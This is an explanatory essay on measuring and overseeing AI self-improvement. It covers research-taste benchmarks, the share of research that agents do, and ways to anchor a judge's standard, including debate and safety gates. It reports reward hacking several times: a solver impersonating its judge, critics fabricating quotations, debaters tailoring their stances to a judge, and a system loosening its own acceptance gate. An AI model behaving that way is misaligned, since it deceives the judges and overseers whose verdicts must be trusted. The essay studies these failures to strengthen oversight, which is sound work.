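The developer should choose the prompts, raters and main measure before seeing any results, and should use separate prompts to choose which version of the model to test. Otherwise, the developer could select a result that was good only by luck. The comparison should also allow both models the same number of tokens. If the trained model uses 3,000 tokens per story, including its reasoning, and the original uses 1,000, the original should get three attempts and submit the one it rates highest. The original's instructions should also include the training criteria, since adding them to the instructions worked better than training in Scale AI's medical experiment.

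Equal computation also matters when comparing training methods. A developer could take the computation RcRL uses for its many comparisons and spend it on a simpler method, such as training the original model to imitate its own highest-rated stories. If the simpler method does as well, the gain came from the extra computation, not RcRL itself.

Both the intended readers and experts should compare the responses, in random order and without knowing their source. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 experts and 131 lay people judged texts without being told whether an AI had written them, because knowing this biases people. Several people should read each pair, so that the developer can measure disagreement and report results for each group. If the responses give advice, experts should count errors separately, and someone should later ask users how the advice worked out.

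Tests also need to control for length. Before *LitBench* balanced its pairs for length, the longer story won 65% of the time. A test can set a common word limit or compare only responses of similar length. Where length is part of quality, as in a medical explanation, evaluators should report results both with and without this control.

Judges from model families not used in training can extend the test to many more prompts. The developer should first check these judges against the human verdicts on this model's own responses, and should show them each pair in both orders, with and without a rubric. As a further precaution, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) has judges compare only stories from another model family.

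The developer should also collect many responses to each prompt and measure their variety. The Vendi score, which Yu and colleagues use, estimates how many distinct kinds of response a set contains. It is 1 if all the responses are identical and 50 if 50 responses have nothing in common. The score depends on how similarity is measured, so people should also count the different plots in a sample.

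The number of prompts matters as much as the number of comparisons. Detecting a 57% preference with 80% probability takes about 400 independent comparisons, but 400 comparisons spread over ten prompts are not independent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* accounts for this by resampling whole prompts when it calculates its margins of error.

If blinded readers prefer the trained model's outputs at equal computation and similar length, and those outputs have not become more error-prone or more alike, the developer has good evidence that the model has improved for those readers on that kind of task. Testing the next round of training requires new prompts and, where possible, new judges, because any decision based on the old results makes the old test part of the training process.

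## Can AI systems judge research well enough to improve AI?

AI research requires choosing questions, interpreting ambiguous results and dropping unproductive ideas, and a program can check only part of that work. Research matters more than most tasks that can't be fully checked, because a system that did it well could improve the methods used to train later systems.

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to find a better way of training models to write short stories. The project involves very different kinds of decisions:

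| Decision | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the training code runs faster? | A clock |
| Which model predicts unseen text better? | The loss, a number that measures prediction error |
| Which model scores higher on a writing benchmark? | A program or a judge, if the benchmark is sound |
| Is a gain of two points real or luck? | Repeat runs, and a view on how many are enough |
| Should the project drop this method? | Judgement about its promise |
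| Was this the right problem to study? | Judgement about its importance |

The last three decisions require what researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results.

### Research with a scoreboard

AI agents, language models that plan and carry out long series of actions, already do well when a fixed test scores their work. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents turned Qwen3-4B-Base into a general assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000 and without a stronger teacher model. It scored 48.2 on tests held back during development, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's assistant built from the same base model.

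Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to correct one kind of misbehaviour in another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour, and the system kept the methods that worked best. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, the agents improved the scores on all ten benchmarks without making the model worse overall. The best automated method overtook experienced human researchers' proposals within six hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. According to the study, this works only as far as the benchmarks reflect what developers want, and people still have to build and maintain the benchmarks.

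Some problems are hard even when they have a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, used the speedrun to try out a new measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. When both spend less than that, the agent achieves more.

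Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimized training process. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. Contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. So even on a task where every result can be checked by timing the training, much of the effort goes into choosing what to try.

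### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure how well models make that choice, separately from programming skill. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, only described experiments and interpreted their results. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training AI models, for 40 hours.

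They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a given score / computing time the model needs for it

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. When two attempts end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower one.

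Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is demanding because the model's figure averages six attempts per task, while the baseline is the best human attempt. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the whole comparison hardly changed the result. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

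The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less protection against mistaking luck for progress than the strongest experts did. They began by running the same experiment several times to see how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

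Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. Some altered a part, but none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either; 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a part. With 40 hours of computing, perhaps nobody has a reason to risk trying to invent something, so TasteVal is weak evidence about who would be better at inventing.

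### Taking the score away

In most of *TasteVal*, the Researcher sees a score after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score in versions of four tasks and told the model only that a hidden measure existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

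Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good proxy test is thus a research skill, and the newer model seems better at it.

*RSI Arena* (2026) replaces the hidden measure with readers' reactions. Ten agents trained chat models, which were then rated against one another and against a model from Nvidia. Between the first and second stages, eight of the ten narrowed their gap to Nvidia's model, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The model that gained most went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its first answers had been too short, so some of the gain is surely real, but the ratings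 alone don't show how much came from answers being more useful rather than just longer.

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is one part of judgement that a program can check without any such proxy, by comparing the prediction with the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Developers could train models directly on this task, because every finished experiment provides the correct answer. This would teach a model which experiments will raise a score, but not whether that score is worth raising.

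### The shadow evaluations

*TasteVal* gives the model a problem and a measure of success, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents only a question. The questions came from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent had to answer each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

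One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it relied on. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for experiments. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and dense writing. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Both authors thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

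The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it argued that no detector of this kind could work, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

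The agents also had plenty of warning. The system's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same faults the authors later found. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool judged the early drafts much more leniently, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

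Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this may be a generation-verification gap, but they point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times but would be useless for choosing the better of two drafts. Testing whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require giving it good papers too.

### Why the two tests disagree

The shadow evaluations used an older model than the one that won on *TasteVal*, but this can't fully explain the gap in results. The older model, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal* (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78), which is statistically indistinguishable from the best experts. *TasteVal* gave it a fixed problem and a quick score. In the shadow evaluations, it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, and the authors rejected its papers as far short of publishable. The missing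 score plausibly explains much of the gap, though the tests also differ in other ways, including that only one required a written paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they released the reviews and many of the logs, and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. That run used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little money to develop the chosen one.

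### Choosing what to study

Neither test let the AI choose its own problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they had a strong preference. A human expert would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

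These labels record experts' opinions about proposals, and the experts could be wrong about what would succeed. Citations provide evidence from after publication. *TastyBench* found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, although it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Tong and colleagues' judge did much better after training on citations, so part of the weakness may come from a lack of training on this task.

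*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models in four research areas, with what researchers went on to do. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% at matching the researchers' ideas. They took up the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans.

A low match could also mean that an idea was brilliant and nobody else had thought of it, but the experts' reviews make this less likely. Without knowing which proposals came from an AI, the experts rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

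*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to propose better ideas if it was rewarded for how well they worked when they were run. The average idea improved, but the best ideas did not, because the model converged on simple ones.

Part of the problem is the training objective. Suppose one model proposes ten safe ideas that each make training 1% faster, while another proposes nine that do nothing and one that makes it 8% faster. The first has the higher average, 1% against 0.8%, so training on the average favours the first model. But a laboratory that can test all ten ideas and keep the best would much rather have the second.

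The same study also tested an evolutionary search, which uses the results to guide the next round of ideas without retraining the model. Within ten rounds, the search found a recipe that cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. This worked better than using the results to retrain the model that generates the ideas.

### Inside the companies

AI companies have begun to report the share of their research that agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents.

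Whether a task can be checked or requires judgement doesn't fully explain these successes. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they completed 58% of analytical tasks. Code can be hard to write even when a test can check it, and an analysis can look complete but contain an error.

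Who comes up with the ideas is a more direct measure of judgement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), which covers the same report, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some said agents lack research taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

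Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the index is partly a self-judgement. If they give Claude too much credit for plans a person had already settled, the index will overstate its role. Having outside researchers rate a sample would measure any overstatement.

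People still direct research even where agents do much of the work. In a September report on its "automated research intern", OpenAI found that agents rarely did high-level planning and that people set the priorities (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Forecasts that depend on taste

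In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

*TasteVal* shows how much forecasts of AI progress depend on research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate for research taste into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development. This raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone produces ever-faster progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones they did.

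Kirgis and colleagues read the evidence more sceptically. They doubt that agents can yet carry out open-ended projects lasting weeks, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume. But they concede that AI development might speed up anyway if enough of the work consists of raising well-defined scores. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of AI research can be measured by such scores.

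### If judgement improves only where results can be measured

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 70 go to work with measurable results and 30 to work that needs human judgement. If AI does the measurable part ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days. Even if that part took no time, the project would take 30 days, so research could become at most about 3.3 times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over the judgement too, or people would have to find ways to do without it.

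An AI with mediocre judgement can still succeed by testing many ideas when experiments take little time and compute and the score is reliable. If one idea in ten works and nobody can tell which, testing ten independent ideas has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and testing 50 almost always finds one. Being able to test many ideas is probably one reason why agents do well at training small models against a fixed test.

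Another advantage of programming is that an agent that gets better at it also gets better at changing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues list among earlier experiments, lets coding agents modify their own code and selects which agents to keep based on their scores on programming tests. Getting better at reviewing papers or judging stories doesn't help an agent rewrite its code.

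As a result, AI could quickly get better at improving models' mathematics and coding, but much more slowly at improving their other skills. A system could test 50 ways of training a model to solve integrals without any human judgments. Testing 50 ways of training it to write stories would require 20,000 judgments from readers, if each test needed 400 independent comparisons to detect a modest preference.

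## Can people keep control of a goal the system helps to define?

Collecting 20,000 readers' verdicts to compare 50 training methods would be slow and expensive. A developer could avoid most of that work by letting the system judge the stories, and by letting it refine its idea of a good story as it improves. But the system would then influence the goal of its own training, and people would need a way to notice and reverse a bad change to that goal. How easily they can do so depends on what the system may change:

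| What the system does | Example | What people can inspect | What people can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes a fixed standard | Trains against a frozen reward model | Its scores on any story they choose | They can replace the reward model |
| Interprets a written standard | Decides whether an ending "feels earned" | The wording, and a sample of verdicts | They can reword the criterion or add examples |
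| Revises the standard | Rewrites its criteria as its stories change | Each version of the criteria, if the developer keeps them | They can reject a revision or restore an old version |

Under a fixed standard, a score of 7 means the same thing in June as it did in January, even if the standard is a bad one. If the standard is written, the model may come to interpret the same words differently. When the system revises the standard, people have to evaluate the revisions as well as the stories. This is harder if the standard exists only in a judge model's parameters, because there is no text to read.

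*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. A program usually supplies the training signal, while people audit the results and decide what to release. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are rare in this literature, though AI companies may not publish everything they try.

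### When the standard moves

Suppose a judge and a policy both change during a round of training, and the average score rises from 6.0 to 7.2. Write V₀ and V₁ for the old and new judges' average scores, and π₀ and π₁ for the old and new policies. Then

V₁(π₁) − V₀(π₀) = [V₀(π₁) − V₀(π₀)] + [V₁(π₁) − V₀(π₁)]

The first bracket is the change under the old standard, and the second is the effect of changing the judge. If the old judge gives the new stories 5.8, they are 0.2 points worse by the old standard, and the new judge's different scoring adds 1.4 points. The developer can calculate these two amounts only by keeping a copy of the old judge.

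*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a judge to decide whether responses met users' requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no outside rubric to correct it. The researchers then repeatedly trained it on its own outputs. It accepted fewer responses after every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same. Its criticisms looked reasonable in each round, so someone reading only the latest ones could have missed the trend.

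The experiment is part of ongoing work and the paper gives no figures, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how often. Drift can also go the other way, as when the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* came to favour high scores.

A developer can check for drift without human labels by having every new judge score the same set of old stories. If the scores change, the developer still won't know whether they got better or worse. A judge that has learned to recognize irony, for example, should change some of its verdicts. To distinguish learning from drift, the developer needs a fixed standard to compare the scores against.

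### A frozen judge

The simplest way to anchor the goal is to use an evaluator that never changes. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* cites a system from Anthropic in which one agent does the work and a separate, fixed evaluator assesses it. This did much better than having one model do both jobs. However, the evaluator was both separate and fixed, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from keeping it fixed.

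Freezing the judge limits how much the policy can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a policy can learn from a frozen judge only the distinctions the judge already makes, so training stops helping once the policy satisfies all of them. A judge can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that further training an evaluator on an old policy's responses could make it worse, while training it on the current policy's responses brought larger gains.

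Chu and colleagues therefore update the judge along with two other models, a Challenger that writes difficult tasks and a Solver that attempts them. The judge learns from pairs of answers that are ranked without using its scores. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the combined answer counts as better than the Solver's answer to the whole task at once.

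This system kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas earlier methods got worse after two. It beat those methods by an average of 8 points on three benchmarks of open-ended tasks. But its judge started as an existing reward model, so the system didn't learn its standard from scratch. The second kind of pair also relies on the combined answer being better, which is plausible for a report but doubtful for fiction. A story about a bear and a seal assembled from separately written scenes may be more complete but less moving, and the judge would still learn to prefer it.

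Freezing the judge avoids this kind of drift but leaves it open to reward hacking.

### A written constitution

People can read a constitution like the one in *Constitutional AI*, argue about a sentence and amend it, which they can't do with a judge model's parameters. But they have to agree on the principles, including whose preferences the principles should reflect.

A constitution leaves room for interpretation. The rule "Don't flatter the user" can stay unchanged while the judge gradually accepts more flattery. A developer can reduce this risk by attaching decided cases to the rule, such as ten replies that count as flattery and ten that don't, and rejecting any new judge that gets them wrong. The judge can still drift on cases unlike those twenty.

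### A small stream of human labels

When people provide labels regularly, the standard for judging a system can change under their supervision. *VeriFine* (2026) applies this approach to a model that reasons about driving. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), when the model stops improving, an agent edits the judge's rubric and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

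The researchers also scored the policy with a fixed evaluator that had reference answers. The policy's score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 over three rounds, a gain of 18%, compared with 22% under the final version of the judge. The two use different scales, so the difference between the gains proves little, but the rise under the fixed evaluator confirms that most of the improvement didn't come from a change in the judge's standard.

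Labelling requires a continuing supply of expert time. The labels also can't correct errors that the experts share or can't see, and people who lack time or information sometimes approve convincing mistakes. For fiction, replacing half of the labellers could change the judge's ratings as much as any training error.

### Periodic outside audit

In an audit, people check a sample of the system's judgments rather than giving feedback in every round of training. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes one such procedure. A person and the LLM judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands; if not, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The company uses the results to update a set of reference cases, on which it tests both new judges and its human raters, since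 either can drift.

This procedure is internal. Outside auditors would have less reason to overlook a problem, but they would need access to the system and the authority to stop a release. Audits also miss rare faults. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none of them. When the person and the judge make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the official label.

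### The case for debate

In the methods so far, people or a judge have to find the policy's faults. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making a second model find them. Two models answer a question and argue before a human judge, and each tries to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If lies usually lose, each model does best by telling the truth. Suppose one model defends a medical explanation that recommends a double dose after a missed one. Its opponent can quote the line in the leaflet that forbids this, and the judge has to check only that line.

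Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable systems. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the original proposal included experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and an analogy with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. The analogy suggests that a judge could evaluate arguments about problems far too hard for it to solve.

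Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three studies in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That rule puts consultancy at a disadvantage, since a model free to choose might have defended the right answer. Many of the gains from debate also came from tests in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see.

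Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge saw everything. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit.

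### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved mathematics problems, and the same model, under other instructions, criticized the solutions. A frozen, weaker model voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that trained on them:

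| Source of reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference at the peak is small, but the difference afterwards matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its responses. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable in tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

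Critics can also exploit the judge. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Training was also slower, because half of each batch went to the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

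Pairwise comparison worked well in fiction, but in another case the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one.

### Human judges and questions of taste

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate and chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while consultancy brought no improvement. The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

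Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those that began in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so adding judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

Weak judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. A judge that relies on the models' consensus will accept any error they share.

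All of these experiments used questions with correct answers, and the theory also assumes that such answers exist. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a debate protocol succeeds if the best strategies lead the first model to answer almost every question correctly. That definition doesn't apply when two readers disagree about a poem and neither is mistaken, and an opponent in a debate can't refute a reader's pleasure in a story.

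Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Before choosing a side, each model read a description of a judge whose views opposed its own. The models often abandoned their earlier position for one that would suit that judge. The real judge, another language model, was not told to hold those views. It usually chose the same side of a question whichever model argued it, with an average consistency of 78% to 86% depending on the debate format. This suggests that its existing opinions mattered more than the arguments. If developers trained models on such verdicts, the models could simply learn the judge's opinions.

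### Safe changes without end

Whichever anchor a developer chooses, a system that keeps modifying itself needs a gate that accepts some changes and rejects others. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can allow endless improvement at limited risk. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The two requirements are

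Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first limits the total risk, and the second lets the gate keep accepting good changes forever.

Suppose the gate is a classifier, which sorts changes by their measurable features, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Scrivens shows that

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where β is between 0 and 1

A gate that accepts fewer bad changes must therefore also reject more good ones. If δₙ falls as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and there is enough overlap, both sums are finite and improvement eventually stops.

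The limit also matters over a finite number of steps. The table assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and that the δₙ add up to 1. It shows how many changes each gate would accept on average if all of them were safe:

| Changes proposed | Best possible classifier | Verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
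| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

A verifier accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change is safe, so δₙ is zero. In the simplest version, the proof starts from a model known to be safe by a margin m. If moving the parameters by one unit can alter the relevant behaviour by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe. If m = 10 and L = 2, for example, the verifier accepts any change smaller than 5 units.

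Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but Scrivens estimated L from samples, so the result isn't a proof. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, and no comparable measure shows whether advice is wise.

The assumptions fit real systems only in part. The theorem assumes there is a fact about whether each change is safe, but there is no such fact when people disagree about the goal. Its main version also assumes that the mix of proposed changes stays the same, although a system that improves will propose different ones. The impossibility result doesn't cover some slower reductions in risk, and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may be good enough for 100 changes or fewer. The verifier accepts only models close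 to the starting model, so the system can't move far, however many changes the verifier accepts. The system can go further only after someone proves that a new starting point is safe.

### Learning within a fixed capacity

A system can also change itself so freely that its test results stop being reliable evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this risk using VC dimension, which measures the capacity of a family of predictors as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. Predictors that classify numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree d can do this with d + 1 points. If a system raises d whenever that improves the fit, it can eventually match any finite set of labels, including random ones.

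A proof shows that a self-modifying learner can still learn reliably if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Reliable learning means that, with enough examples from any unchanging source, the learner very probably finds a predictor nearly as good as the best one available to it.

Their two-gate rule enforces this condition. The first gate requires

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

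Here ε allows for chance in the measurement, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The second gate requires the new version to stay within a family of predictors whose capacity is at most K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. Every accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is 2 points, the system can accept at most ten changes. The rule therefore does not allow the endless improvement that Scrivens requires.

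The guarantee requires many validation examples. The allowance ε shrinks roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. If K is 10,000, getting ε down to 5 points takes about 4 million examples, ignoring constants. Language models have billions of parameters, and capacity generally grows with parameter count, so the bound is probably far too loose to certify a real training run. For fiction, a reader would also have to judge each validation example.

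The proof assumes independent examples from an unchanging source and a fixed measure of error. It doesn't cover a system that revises its standard, because that changes the measure of error. The gate must also stay intact. A system that can edit the gate may gain by loosening it, and a second gate to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to solve this regress, but they suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit.

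### Does human judgement hold the system back?

Chu and colleagues call reliance on human annotators a fundamental bottleneck for systems that may eventually surpass human intelligence. But Carro and colleagues, citing their AI judges' mixed results, warn against fully automated training in high-stakes settings. The survey by Chen and colleagues offers some support for this caution. It reports that most new systems that revise their own drafts rely on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code, after purely internal self-correction proved unreliable.

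People become a bottleneck if they have to grade every response, but they can control the standard with much less work. If a system revises its judge ten times, testing each revision on 400 new comparisons takes 4,000 human verdicts, while the judge may score millions of responses. Chen and colleagues also distinguish checking results from choosing what deserves to be evaluated. Better verifiers would reduce the work of checking, but they wouldn't settle what to evaluate.

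A harder problem arises when the system's judgement becomes better than its supervisors', because training on their verdicts could then hold it back. In medicine or business, measured results can eventually show that the experts were wrong. But readers' responses are a large part of what makes a story good, so if no reader agrees with the system's verdicts, even after time to reconsider, the system has probably adopted a different goal. Tastes also change, and a standard that people set in 2026 may not suit readers in 2036, so someone will have to keep asking readers what they think is good.
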